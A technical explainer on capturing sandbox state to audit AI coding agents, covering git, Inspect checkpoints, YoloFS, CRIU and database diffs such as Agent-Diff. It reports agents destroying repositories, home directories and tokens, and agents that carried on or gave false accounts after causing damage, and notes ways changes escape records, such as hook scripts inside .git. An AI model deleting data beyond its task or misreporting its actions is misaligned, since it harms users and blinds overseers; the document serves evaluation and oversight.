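export GIT_DIR=/rec/shop.git GIT_WORK_TREE=/srv/shop/app
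git init
git add -A -f && git commit -m before
# the agent works
git add -A -f && git commit -m after
git diff HEAD~1 HEAD
```

A Git diff includes the changed lines and the full text of deleted files, which neither `zfs diff` nor a manifest provides. Git infers a rename when a deleted file and a new one have similar contents, so a file that the agent renamed and largely rewrote appears as a deletion and a creation.

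Git records whether a file is executable but no other permissions, and it leaves out owners and empty directories. It also never tracks anything named `.git`. If the agent adds a script to `/app/.git/hooks`, where git will run it at the next commit, the hidden repository does not record it. Tracking `/srv/shop` instead of `/srv/shop/app` would be worse, because git would find the project's own repository inside, save only the ID of its latest commit and miss every edit the agent had not committed.

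The `-f` option in the example matters because git otherwise skips files listed in the project's `.gitignore`. Zhong and colleagues point out that these files are often sensitive or large. They also note that an agent can delete or overwrite the history if it can reach the directory that holds it. In one incident they collected, Claude Code ran a recursive deletion from the top of a project instead of its build folder and destroyed the `.git` directory, including at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. A hidden repository elsewhere in the user's home directory would have survived that command, but many coding agents run with the user's privileges and can write there too.

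### Restic backups in Inspect and Hawk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how its evaluation framework, Inspect, can save a long evaluation as it runs and resume it after a crash. Inspect saves the agent's messages and makes a restic backup of selected directories in the sandbox. Restic stores only the data that changed since the previous backup. The documentation calls each save a checkpoint, although the save doesn't contain the memory of running processes.

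By default, Inspect backs up only the home directory of the sandbox's user. In the shop example, that would probably miss every change the agent made, since `/app`, `/var/lib/shop` and the system's Python packages are all elsewhere. A task's author can name other directories, but that list replaces the default, so it must include the home directory if that should still be backed up. Inspect does not accept `/` as a path. It also skips every directory called `.cache`, at any depth, even inside a directory the author named.

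Inspect makes backups only between turns, by default after every 500,000 tokens, so a long command delays the next backup until it returns. If a backup fails, Inspect logs a warning and the evaluation continues. Inspect deletes all the backups when an evaluation finishes successfully, so a researcher who wants to compare them must set `retention` to `retain`. Restic's `diff` command can compare them, but it needs the repository's password because Inspect encrypts each sample's backups. Inspect can instead save a complete, unencrypted archive each time, which any archive program can open.

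METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, a Hawk checkpoint includes files from the sandbox only if the task or the run's configuration names directories to save. Otherwise, it contains only the transcript and other information from the host. Checkpointing is off by default and works only with agents written to support it. With any other agent, Hawk produces no checkpoints and gives no warning, so METR advises a short trial run first. Hawk keeps the backups after the run ends, which is useful for later comparison, but storage use grows until someone deletes them.

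Both systems protect work that is hard to redo from being lost in a crash, as their developers intended. They serve as a record of what the agent changed only if someone lists every relevant directory before the run.

### How often harm reaches beyond the project

Zhong and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much a narrow scope matters. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed the result.

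They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Among the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding those with unknown impact, overwriting and other writes made up 44% of cases, deletion 39% and leaks of secrets 17%.

Harm reached beyond the project directory in 42% of the cases, affecting system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. One agent trying to fix a missing header file removed all the tools for compiling programs. Another damaged a settings file while installing a server, then deleted the file along with the user's access tokens.

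A tool that snapshots only the project would have shown none of this outside damage. Snapshotting the whole disk would still not show all 42%, because leaking a secret usually means reading a file and sending it somewhere, which changes nothing on the disk. A better estimate of what the wider scope adds is 29%, the combined share of cases involving system files and the user's other files. Inspect's default would cover many of the user's files but miss the system files, along with any project outside the home directory.

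These percentages describe harm that people chose to report, so they don't show how often agents in general change files outside a project, and they probably over-represent dramatic losses. Most of the agents were also working on people's own computers, which hold more personal documents than a benchmark sandbox does. Package managers in a sandbox still write to system directories, though.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on the agent's own account. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account another 11% of the time. In one incident, Claude Code deleted the files in a user's home directory, and the logs didn't contain the exact command. Comparing the directory before and after the deletion would have identified every lost file.

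Even a snapshot of the whole disk can lack files that are stored online. An agent moving 110 legal documents copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud leaves on a computer when the real files are online, and then deleted the originals. A local snapshot would have contained the same placeholders.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that records the effects of each command across the whole disk, and presented it at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. YoloFS sits on top of the existing file system, so users don't have to move their data. Every command from the agent runs with YoloFS as its root directory, so edits to `/etc` or the user's home directory go through it just as edits to the project do.

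YoloFS stages all changes. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the original stays where it is, and YoloFS stores the new version separately. The agent's later commands work with the new version. The agent can't commit the changes to the real disk or discard them. The user does one or the other at the end, after reviewing the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed.

The record has three parts: a store that holds the contents of new and edited files, a table in memory that maps each path to its current contents, and a journal on disk that lists the changes to that table. Renaming a 5 GB file changes two table entries, one for the old path and one for the new, and adds one line to the journal, whereas OverlayFS would copy all 5 GB.

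After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command opens a staged file for writing, YoloFS first makes a new copy, so the earlier version is still available. Each journal line also records what the path referred to before the change. YoloFS can therefore summarise a command's changes from the lines between two markers, without rebuilding the whole earlier state.

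The summary lists net changes, so it omits a temporary file that the command created and then deleted. The journal has a line for the creation and another for the deletion, so it is more informative than two ordinary snapshots. But it is not a complete event trace, because further writes to a file that the command has already staged add no lines.

YoloFS also shows the summary to the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot if it decides that a command did something wrong. A ZFS rollback discards the abandoned changes, but YoloFS keeps them in its journal, so the user can later see what the agent undid. Returning to a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file that has no rule yet, and it records the requests and refusals in the journal.

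To test the summaries, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command does hidden damage, such as a formatter that deletes documentation or a packaging script that deletes the source code. In three tasks, a single readable script does the damage. In the other eight, the damage is hidden behind a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. They gave the tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and didn't tell it to look for damage.

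Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining one, it decompiled the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 tasks. In one of these, a code checker had deleted two files, which the agent found unusual for such a tool. In the other three tasks, the agent read the summary and accepted the changes. One involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The changes were still staged, so the real disk was unharmed in all 11 tasks.

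This is good evidence that a list of changed files helps an agent notice obvious damage. But the researchers chose tiny projects, with 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected changes easier to spot. In a real project, one command might change thousands of files, and two wrong deletions would be much harder to find in the summary.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file, to check whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it, because YoloFS prompts the user about files outside the project and lets commands inside the project run freely.

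YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at within 2% of the speed of ext4, a standard Linux file system, in every test. OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower for writes and for reads of data already in memory. Adding snapshots made commits slower but didn't otherwise slow YoloFS down. The researchers' OverlayFS set-up failed at about 50 snapshots, when the list of layers became too long for the kernel. In a longer test that involved building the Linux kernel and applying a series of patches, YoloFS matched ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

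YoloFS records only what happens to files. Zhong and colleagues leave web applications, cloud services and other outside systems to separate tools. In the shop example, discarding the staged changes would not cancel the test payment.

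## Processes and memory

Records of file changes miss much of what a running program stores in memory. Red Hat's *Chapter 22. Creating and restoring container checkpoints* describes a small web server that returns a number and adds one to it after each request, keeping the number only in memory. If an agent restarts this server, the number goes back to its starting value and no file changes.

Linux exposes most of a process's state through files under `/proc`, in a directory named after the process number. The table shows invented values for process 212, the development server that the agent left running in the shop example.

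| Part of the state | Value for the shop's server | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the process tree | Child of process 1 | `/proc/212/stat` |
| Command line | `python3 serve.py --port 8000` | `/proc/212/cmdline` |
| Environment variables | `SHOP_DB=/var/lib/shop/shop.db` | `/proc/212/environ` |
| Open files and sockets | `shop.db`, and a socket listening on port 8000 | `/proc/212/fd` |
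| Memory regions | The Python program, its libraries and its working data | `/proc/212/maps` |

The `environ` file contains the environment variables the process started with. If the agent later sets a variable in its own shell with `export`, the file doesn't change, although commands started from that shell inherit the new value. Running `env` in the agent's shell before and after the run shows the change.

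### Listing processes and open ports

The cheapest record is a list of processes and a list of open ports:

```
docker exec shop-run ps -eo pid,ppid,lstart,args > /rec/ps-before.txt
docker exec shop-run ss -tulnp > /rec/ports-before.txt
```

The evaluator repeats both commands after the run and compares the files with `diff`. For the shop, the new lines might be:

```
212  1  Mon Nov  2 10:14:31 2026  python3 serve.py --port 8000
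tcp  LISTEN  0  128  0.0.0.0:8000  0.0.0.0:*  users:(("python3",pid=212,fd=3))
```

The first line shows the new process and the second shows the port it opened. The address `0.0.0.0` means the server accepts connections on every network interface, which an evaluator might care about more than the process itself. The server's parent is process 1 because the shell that started it exited and Linux reassigned the server to the container's first process, so the listing no longer shows which command launched it.

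Each listing also includes the `ps` command that produced it, so the evaluator should filter that line out. Small images often lack `ps` and `ss`, and an agent with administrator rights could replace them. `docker top` avoids both problems for processes because it runs `ps` on the host, but it prints the host's process numbers, which differ from those inside the container.

A listing shows little about what a process is doing. If the agent had started the server before editing `cart.py`, the server might still be running the old code, but its line in the listing would look the same.

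### Matching processes between snapshots

Matching processes across two listings requires comparing both their numbers and their start times, because Linux reuses process numbers. If number 212 belonged to a test program in the first listing and belongs to the web server in the second, a comparison by number alone would treat them as one process that changed, when actually the test program exited and the web server started. The start time that `ps` prints can shift by a second between runs because of rounding, so a script should use the exact value in field 22 of `/proc/212/stat`.

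The same problem affects tools that save memory. Guo and colleagues explain that a tool that relied on process numbers and saved only the memory changed since its last snapshot could combine a new process's changes with the old memory of an unrelated, exited process with the same number. CRIU, the tool they used, compares start times to prevent this.

A process can also replace its program through the `exec` system call, which leaves its number and start time the same, so the evaluator has to compare command lines to notice. Restarting a service brings back the same program with a new number and start time. An evaluator should match by command line and port to find out whether the shop's database server is still available, and by number and start time to find out whether anything restarted it.

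### How CRIU saves a process tree

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves checkpoints of running processes to disk and can restart them later. CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* describes the procedure:

1. CRIU starts from one process number, follows the lists of threads and children in `/proc`, and stops each process it finds. It does this through ptrace, the kernel interface that debuggers use.
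2. It reads each process's memory regions and open files from `/proc`, and gets the processor registers through ptrace.
3. It inserts a piece of helper code into each process. A few bytes go in first and ask the kernel for memory, and CRIU copies the rest of the code there. The helper runs inside the process, where it can collect the process's credentials and the contents of its memory.
4. CRIU writes everything to image files. There are separate files for each part of the state, and the memory pages take up the most space, according to Red Hat's *CRIU*.
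5. It removes the helper, puts back the original code and detaches.

By default, CRIU then kills the processes. The `--leave-running` option lets them continue.

To restore a checkpoint, CRIU recreates the process tree, reopens the files and puts the memory back at its old addresses. This works even for some complicated services. *OneBarrier* (2026), a study of fault tolerance, reports saving and restoring a PostgreSQL server with several processes and shared memory. After the restore, the data was identical byte for byte and the server still worked.

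The container programs Docker and Podman have their own working commands for running CRIU, and an evaluator should use those. *CRIU* (2024), a paper on scientific computing, describes failed attempts to run CRIU directly on jobs inside containers, even with administrator rights.

### Comparing two checkpoints

With Podman, the evaluator can save a checkpoint before and after the run and compare them with checkpointctl, a tool for analysing container checkpoints:

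```
podman container checkpoint --leave-running -e /rec/before.tar shop-run
# the agent works
podman container checkpoint --leave-running -e /rec/after.tar shop-run
checkpointctl diff /rec/before.tar /rec/after.tar
```

The sample output in checkpoint-restore's *checkpointctl* lists one new process, number 42, running the cryptocurrency miner `xmrig`. It also gives a count of three unchanged processes and a memory increase of 0.15 MB. For the shop, the process section would list the development server.

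More detail requires listing each checkpoint separately and comparing the lists. The `checkpointctl inspect` command can print open files, mounts, command lines and environment variables, according to ManKier's *checkpointctl-inspect*. CRIU's own image tool, CRIT, works on the image files inside the archive. CRIU's *CRIT* documents a command that converts an image to readable JSON text, and others that list the process tree, the open files and the memory regions:

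```
crit x /rec/after/checkpoint ps
crit x /rec/after/checkpoint fds
crit x /rec/after/checkpoint mems
```

Comparing the lists of memory regions can show that a process has loaded a new compiled library or allocated a large block of memory. Comparing their contents is much less useful, because nothing indicates which bytes hold a price and which hold a counter. Programs also change their memory constantly without doing anything important. Python, for example, updates an object's reference count even when code merely uses the object. If a server restarts, Linux usually places its memory at different addresses, so a comparison by address finds differences almost everywhere.

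Dong and colleagues found that an average of 12.2% of process memory changed at each step of their code-repair agent, a far larger share than for files. The measurement covered the agent's own worker process, which ran inside the sandbox, so much of the change probably came from the agent program's bookkeeping rather than its commands.

Searching memory for known text is more practical than comparing memory snapshots. In one example from checkpoint-restore, a user starts a PostgreSQL container with the password `mysecret`, saves a checkpoint and finds the password by searching the memory of the container's first process. A checkpoint can therefore contain every secret the agent's programs used, so the evaluator has to store it as carefully as the secrets themselves.

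In *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026) attacked a vulnerable web application while saving checkpoints of its container. They compared two checkpoints taken four seconds apart, which differed by a new thread and an open network connection. They then searched that thread's memory and found the attacker's database query, which tested whether the administrator's password began with a 7.

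In a second attack, a scheduled task ran a short Python program that read private data from a web server's memory and sent it away. The program never wrote its code to a file. Stoyanov and colleagues saved 19 checkpoints in 43 seconds and recovered both the code and the destination address, neither of which appeared in the container's logs or files. Because they had staged the attacks themselves, the cases show that the checkpoints contained the evidence, but not how easily an investigator who didn't know what had happened would find it.

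### Soft-dirty page tracking

Linux can mark the parts of memory that a process has written to, which spares a tool from saving or comparing all of it. The kernel divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and keeps an entry for each page a process uses. One bit in that entry is the soft-dirty bit. Emelyanov (2013), in *Soft-Dirty PTEs*, explains how to use it:

1. Write `4` to `/proc/212/clear_refs`, which clears the bit on all of the process's pages.
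2. Let the process run.
3. Read the entries in `/proc/212/pagemap`. If bit 55 of an entry is set, the process has written to that page since the reset.

The reset also makes every page read-only. The first time the process writes to a page, the processor interrupts it and hands control to the kernel, which sets the soft-dirty bit and makes the page writable again. Later writes to the page don't cause an interruption, so the bit doesn't record how many there were.

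The kernel sets the bit when a page is written, without comparing the old and new contents. If the shop's server overwrites a price of 9.99 with 9.99, the page counts as written. So does a page that the server changes and then changes back. A list of soft-dirty pages can therefore include pages with no net change, much as a container's writable layer can contain files that no program altered. To find the net change, the evaluator has to compare the contents of the marked pages in the two checkpoints.

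New memory regions always start out marked. Otherwise, if a process released a region and created another at the same address, the old marks would disappear with the old region. Guo and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint also creates new regions, so every page is marked afterwards. Each process has its own marks. When two processes share memory, a write by one doesn't mark the page for the other, so a tool has to check both.

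CRIU uses these marks for incremental checkpoints, which contain only the pages written since the previous checkpoint. According to CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring*, `--track-mem` turns on the tracking and `--prev-images-dir` points to the earlier checkpoint. Each incremental checkpoint depends on earlier ones, so the evaluator must keep those too.

### What CRIU can't save

CRIU stops with an error when it finds something it can't save, which is better for an evaluator than a record that leaves something out without warning. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* separates cases that need an extra option from those that don't work at all.

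Network connections are the most common obstacle. By default, CRIU saves a group of processes only if they have no connections to anything outside the group. The option `--tcp-established` lets it save open TCP connections, but only the sandbox's end of them. The program at the other end keeps running and may have closed the connection by the time CRIU restores the checkpoint. This is a particular problem when the harness runs inside the sandbox, because it may hold an open connection to the model. Dong and colleagues moved those connections into a separate process that their checkpoints leave out.

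Saving file locks also requires an option, `--file-locks`, because CRIU can't determine whether a process outside the group depends on the lock too. SQLite locks its database file during a transaction, so without the option, a checkpoint of the shop could fail if taken during a purchase.

CRIU generally can't save a process that is using a hardware device, because part of the state is inside the device and each device works differently. Simple virtual devices such as `/dev/null` are exceptions, and plugins can add support for particular hardware. Graphical programs are also hard to save, because the display server holds part of their state.

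CRIU also can't save a process that has a debugger attached, because it needs to control the process through ptrace and Linux allows only one program at a time to do that. `strace`, a common tool for logging system calls, uses ptrace too, so an evaluator who records an event trace with it can't checkpoint the traced processes with CRIU while `strace` is attached.

### Snapshots of a whole virtual machine

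If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the evaluator can save the entire machine instead. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, pauses it and saves its memory, its processor registers and the state of its virtual devices, which the hypervisor itself provides. The saved memory includes the machine's own kernel, so file locks, debuggers and a graphical desktop inside the machine do not prevent a snapshot. Connections to other computers remain a problem because the snapshot contains only one end of each.

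A snapshot of memory may not include the disk. In Dong and colleagues' comparison of sandbox tools, snapshots from the hypervisor Firecracker save processes but not files, so the user needs a separate disk snapshot. E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems for agents, save both.

A virtual machine snapshot is harder to interpret than a CRIU checkpoint. CRIU writes labelled lists of processes and open files, while the hypervisor saves one large block of memory in which the same information is scattered among the kernel's data. Memory-forensics programs such as Volatility can reconstruct the lists, but it is often easier to start a copy of the machine from the snapshot and run `ps` and `ss` inside it. The copy should have no network access, because its programs will continue from where they stopped and could repeat a request to an outside service.

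### Capturing files and processes together

A process checkpoint depends on files. CRIU doesn't save memory pages that still match a file on disk, such as most of a program's code, because it can reload them from the file. It also reopens files by their paths, so the same directory tree has to exist when it restores a process.

Suppose the evaluator runs CRIU with `--leave-running` to save the shop's server while a customer is uploading a photo to `/tmp/upload-7`. The server resumes, finishes the upload and moves the photo to `/app/static`. A second later, the evaluator takes a snapshot of the files. The process record shows the server with `/tmp/upload-7` open, but the file record has no file at that path. The evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent deleted it, and restoring the two records together would probably fail.

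Restoring only the files or only the process to an earlier state creates the same kind of mismatch, as Dong and colleagues explain. If only the files are restored, the running process still holds contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while a process restored without its files holds data in memory from files that have since changed.

The solution is to freeze the processes, save both their state and the files, and then let the processes continue. According to Arch Linux's copy of the CRIU manual, a process left running can delete files or alter its connections before anyone saves them. CRIU can run a script after saving the processes but before releasing them, and the evaluator can use that script to take the file-system snapshot. Guo and colleagues' Planarian follows the same order with CRIU and ZFS. By contrast, *CUSTOS* (2026), a system for preserving evidence from compromised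 containers, exports the files after capturing memory. According to the paper, the two don't form a single atomic snapshot.

A simpler method at the end of a run is to omit `--leave-running`. CRIU then kills the processes once it has saved them, so they can't change any files before the evaluator copies the files.

### Rebuilding machines for SWE-Residual

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CRIU to test whether coding agents can finish work that another agent has wrongly submitted as complete. They first had agents based on three inexpensive models attempt tasks from the benchmarks DeepSWE, where the work changes a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, where it can change a whole machine. They kept the attempts that an agent had declared complete but that failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

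For DeepSWE, Li and colleagues saved the changes to the repository as a patch and applied it to a clean copy. A patch was not enough for Terminal-Bench, where agents had installed software and in some cases left virtual machines running in the emulator QEMU. There, they had recorded the commands and other input that the first agent sent to the terminal. They replayed this input in a fresh environment, then used CRIU to make a Docker checkpoint of the files and live processes. Every later run started from its own restored copy. If QEMU had been running, they checked after restoring that the virtual machine and the services needed for the task still worked.

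Of the 37 Terminal-Bench states that passed human review, 33 remained after this process. The replay failed for one, two were unusable, and one either produced no valid test result or no longer failed the tests. These checks confirm that a rebuilt machine works and that the task is still unsolved, but they don't compare the rebuilt machine with the one the first agent left. The two could differ if, for example, a replayed command downloaded a newer version of a package. A checkpoint taken at the end of the original run would have avoided this uncertainty.

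Li and colleagues then gave five other models the same tasks, both from the original clean state and from the inherited one. The agents received only the original request, with no hint that an earlier attempt had failed. All five succeeded less often from the inherited state, by 21 to 35 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 21 to 54 points on DeepSWE. The best of them on Terminal-Bench, GPT-6-Sol, fell from 71% to 37%.

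In the DeepSWE results, the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents always looked at the earlier changes but mostly accepted them. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. When the same agents began from the clean state, they passed 73% to 88% of those tests. In one case, an agent inspected the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, and submitted the work without changing a file.

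The Terminal-Bench result is less certain because it covers only 21 tasks, each worth almost five percentage points. Li and colleagues also didn't test inherited files and inherited processes separately, so the results don't show how much the running processes contributed to the drop.

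## Databases

Unlike a memory page, a database labels each value with a table name, a column name and usually a key that identifies the row. An evaluator can therefore record a change in the same terms as the task, for example that the price of product 2 went from 24 to 21. To do this, the evaluator has to query the database for its rows, because the files that hold them are much harder to compare.

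Suppose that the shop's `products` table had these contents, with invented prices in whole dollars:

| id | name | Price before the run | Price after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mug | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Teapot | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | Tray | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | Kettle | no such row | 39 |

### Copying or hashing the files

If the hash of a SQLite file such as `shop.db` changes, something in the file has changed, but not necessarily a row. For example, the `VACUUM` command compacts the file by rearranging its contents. SQLite also normally increases a counter in the file's header with every write transaction, so the file differs even if the agent changes a price and then restores it.

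The hash can also stay the same when a row changes. If the new price is still in SQLite's write-ahead log, `shop.db-wal`, an evaluator who hashes only `shop.db` misses the change.

The PostgreSQL database server spreads its data over hundreds of files and keeps recent changes in memory. Routine housekeeping rewrites some of these files, and even reading a row can alter one, because PostgreSQL may mark the row to show that the transaction that wrote it has finished. If the files are copied one by one while the server runs, PostgreSQL may be unable to open the copy. It can start from a copy of a single ZFS or Btrfs snapshot of the whole data directory, as it would after a power cut, and the evaluator can then query the database.

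### Logical dumps

A logical dump is a text file of SQL commands that would rebuild the database. SQLite and PostgreSQL both have a command that produces one, and both read all the tables as they stood at a single moment, even if other programs are writing. For the shop:

```
sqlite3 /srv/shop/data/shop.db .dump > /rec/db-before.sql
# the agent works
sqlite3 /srv/shop/data/shop.db .dump > /rec/db-after.sql
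diff /rec/db-before.sql /rec/db-after.sql
```

Apart from line numbers, the result is:

```
< INSERT INTO products VALUES(2,'Teapot',24);
> INSERT INTO products VALUES(2,'Teapot',21);
> INSERT INTO products VALUES(4,'Kettle',39);
```

A dump also contains the definitions of tables, indexes and triggers, so comparing two dumps shows whether the agent added a column or removed a trigger. In PostgreSQL, a dump also includes the counters that number new rows. If an agent adds a product and then deletes it, neither dump contains the row, but the counter has usually increased by one.

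PostgreSQL dumps are harder to compare line by line. When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version elsewhere in the table, and `pg_dump` prints rows in the order they are stored. A single changed price can therefore appear as a deletion in one place and an addition hundreds of lines later. pgEdge, a PostgreSQL company, warns in its documentation that dumps need sorting first, take up a lot of space and can take hours to compare for large tables. Exporting each table in order of its primary key, the column or columns that identify each row, solves the ordering problem but not the problems of space and time.

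A checksum of the whole table is compact but doesn't locate the change. pgEdge's method splits the table into ranges of primary keys and compares a hash for each range, so only the ranges that differ need further checking. SQLite's `sqldiff` program compares two database files row by row and prints the SQL commands that would turn one into the other. For the shop, it would print one `UPDATE` and one `INSERT`.

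### Row-level diffs in Agent-Diff

Agent-Diff, a benchmark that Pysklo and colleagues published in February 2026, compares rows inside PostgreSQL instead of exporting them. It tests agents on replicas of four business services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes shell commands that send requests to the services' normal web addresses. The sandbox redirects these requests to the replicas, which keep all their data in PostgreSQL tables.

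Each run has its own schema, which in PostgreSQL is a named group of tables:

1. Agent-Diff copies a template schema, including its data, under a new name.
2. It saves a copy of every table as the "before" snapshot.
3. The agent works, and the replica writes only to the tables in that run's schema.
4. Agent-Diff saves a second copy of every table as the "after" snapshot.
5. It compares the snapshots and later deletes the schema.

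Every run of a task starts from the same rows, and many runs can share a server without affecting each other. No other user writes to the schema, so the diff contains only changes the agent's requests caused.

Pysklo and colleagues define the diff of a table T with three formulas:

- added = T_after \ T_before
- deleted = T_before \ T_after
- updated = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "rows of the left table that are not in the right one", and pk is the primary key. In the third formula, x is the original row and x′ is the updated one.

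For the shop's `products` table, the formulas give:

| List | Rows |
|---|---|
| Added | (2, Teapot, 21) and (4, Kettle, 39) |
| Deleted | (2, Teapot, 24) |
| Updated | (2, Teapot, 24) → (2, Teapot, 21) |

The teapot appears in all three lists, because a set difference compares whole rows and treats the row with the new price as a different row. Only the kettle belongs in the "added" list, and the "deleted" list should be empty. The remedy is to count a row as added only if its key is missing from the earlier snapshot, and as deleted only if its key is missing from the later one. In PostgreSQL, the corrected query for added rows is:

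```
SELECT * FROM products_snapshot_after a
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM products_snapshot_before b WHERE b.id = a.id);
```

The paper's appendix repeats the formulas. It describes finding added and deleted rows with SQL's `EXCEPT` operator and updated rows by matching primary keys, but doesn't mention removing the updated rows from the lists of insertions and deletions. However, in the introduction to their software, Pysklo and colleagues describe the list of insertions as new records that the agent created, which would exclude the teapot.

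The benchmark's results also suggest that the software handles updates correctly. Updates are involved in 93% of the calendar tasks, and an unexplained addition or deletion reduces a task's score to zero. If every updated row also counted as an addition and a deletion, almost no agent could score on these tasks, yet the best model scored 87.5 out of 100. The software must either leave updated rows out of its lists of additions and deletions or ignore those extra entries when it grades.

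A home-made diff can also mishandle missing values. SQL represents a missing value as `NULL`, and comparing anything with `NULL` using `<>` gives neither true nor false. A query that uses `<>` to find changed rows therefore misses a task that had no assignee and then gained one. PostgreSQL's `IS DISTINCT FROM` detects this change.

### Changed keys and tables without keys

Matching rows by primary key works only while the key stays the same. In Doltgres, a PostgreSQL-compatible database with built-in version control, a change to a key column appears as an insertion and a deletion, according to the documentation page *Diff*. If the agent renumbers the teapot from 2 to 20, the diff shows one product removed and another added, though a person would call it the same product.

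If an agent deletes a teapot's row from the `products` table and creates it again with the same number and price, the diff of `products` is empty. But a database often deletes dependent rows along with the row they refer to, so the teapot's customer reviews may be gone. The deletion then shows up only in the diff of the reviews table.

Some tables have no primary key, often because they hold logs. Doltgres treats the entire row as the key in these tables, so every edit appears as an insertion and a deletion. The evaluator can still see the old and new values but has to guess which belong together.

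Duplicate rows are another problem for tables without keys. Suppose a stock log contains two identical rows, each recording the sale of one mug, and the agent deletes one of them. `EXCEPT` discards duplicates before it compares, so it finds no difference. PostgreSQL's `EXCEPT ALL` takes the number of copies into account and returns the one missing row. If a database lacks that operator, the evaluator can compare the number of copies of each row in the two snapshots.

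### The closed-world check

To grade a run, Agent-Diff compares the diff with a list of assertions, each describing one expected change. In the format that *Evaluation DSL* documents, the assertions for the shop could be:

```
{
  "strict": true,
  "assertions": [
    {"diff_type": "changed", "entity": "products",
     "where": {"id": {"eq": 2}},
     "expected_changes": {"price": {"to": {"eq": 21}}}},
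    {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "products",
     "where": {"name": {"eq": "Kettle"}},
     "expected_count": 1}
  ]
}
```

The closed-world check then compares each change in the diff against the assertions. Any change that matches none of them counts as a side effect and fails the run, unless it affects only fields that the task's author has told Agent-Diff to ignore.

Ignored fields are necessary because software changes some values automatically. If `products` had a column for the time of the last edit, its value would differ in every run and no author could predict it. The example in Agent-Diff's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for developers, ignores `created_at` and `modified_at` in all tables.

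Even when some fields are ignored, rows that an application adds automatically still show up in the comparison. If the shop adds a row to a `price_history` table whenever a price changes, the task's author has to expect that row too, or every correct run will fail. An author who ignores too many fields will miss real changes. For example, if the agent must not move any meetings in a calendar task, the comparison has to include start and end times.

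An assertion can also be too loose. The kettle assertion checks only the name, so a kettle priced at 3,900 dollars would pass. The test writer has to list the price as well.

The documentation describes the `strict` setting as a check for extra changed fields, but the paper's rule also covers unexpected insertions and deletions. Anyone reusing the software should test it with an unexpected row before relying on it.

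The check affects the score as well as the pass rate. For each task, the score is

clean × (number of assertions satisfied),

where "clean" is 1 if the diff contains no side effects and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the sum of these values divided by the total number of assertions, so tasks with more assertions count for more. A run passes only if it is clean and satisfies every assertion.

In the shop, an agent that changes the teapot's price but forgets the kettle gets one point out of two. An agent that makes both changes but also deletes the mug gets zero. That zero is reasonable if the mug matters, since a shop owner would prefer unfinished work to lost data. But an agent that adds a harmless label nobody asked for also gets zero under this rule.

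The rule also depends on each task having one correct outcome. Pysklo and colleagues deliberately made some prompts vaguer by removing identifiers or adding similar-looking records. They rate 20 of the 224 tasks as highly ambiguous and 103 as moderately ambiguous. When a request allows several reasonable outcomes, a closed-world check fails every one that its author didn't foresee.

### What Agent-Diff found

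The minimum number of service requests per task ranges from 1 to 24 and averages 5.3 across the 224 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted the prompts and assertions, and in many cases the starting data. Human reviewers then checked that an agent could complete each task. In 147 tasks, the agent has to look up the identifiers it needs because the prompt doesn't contain them.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, all inexpensive ones from 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. These are the results when the agents received no documentation for the services, with three attempts per task:

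| Model | Score | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

Giving the agents documentation for the relevant service raised the pass rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The average score rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. The clearest gains were on tasks that used Box's Hub feature. Box opened this feature to outside programs in July 2025, too late for most of the models to have learned about it in training.

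Pysklo and colleagues' tables don't show how many runs made every requested change and failed only because of a side effect. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the errors in 4,032 runs, but the six categories they report cover causes such as faulty reasoning, wrong parameters and unfinished work, not side effects.

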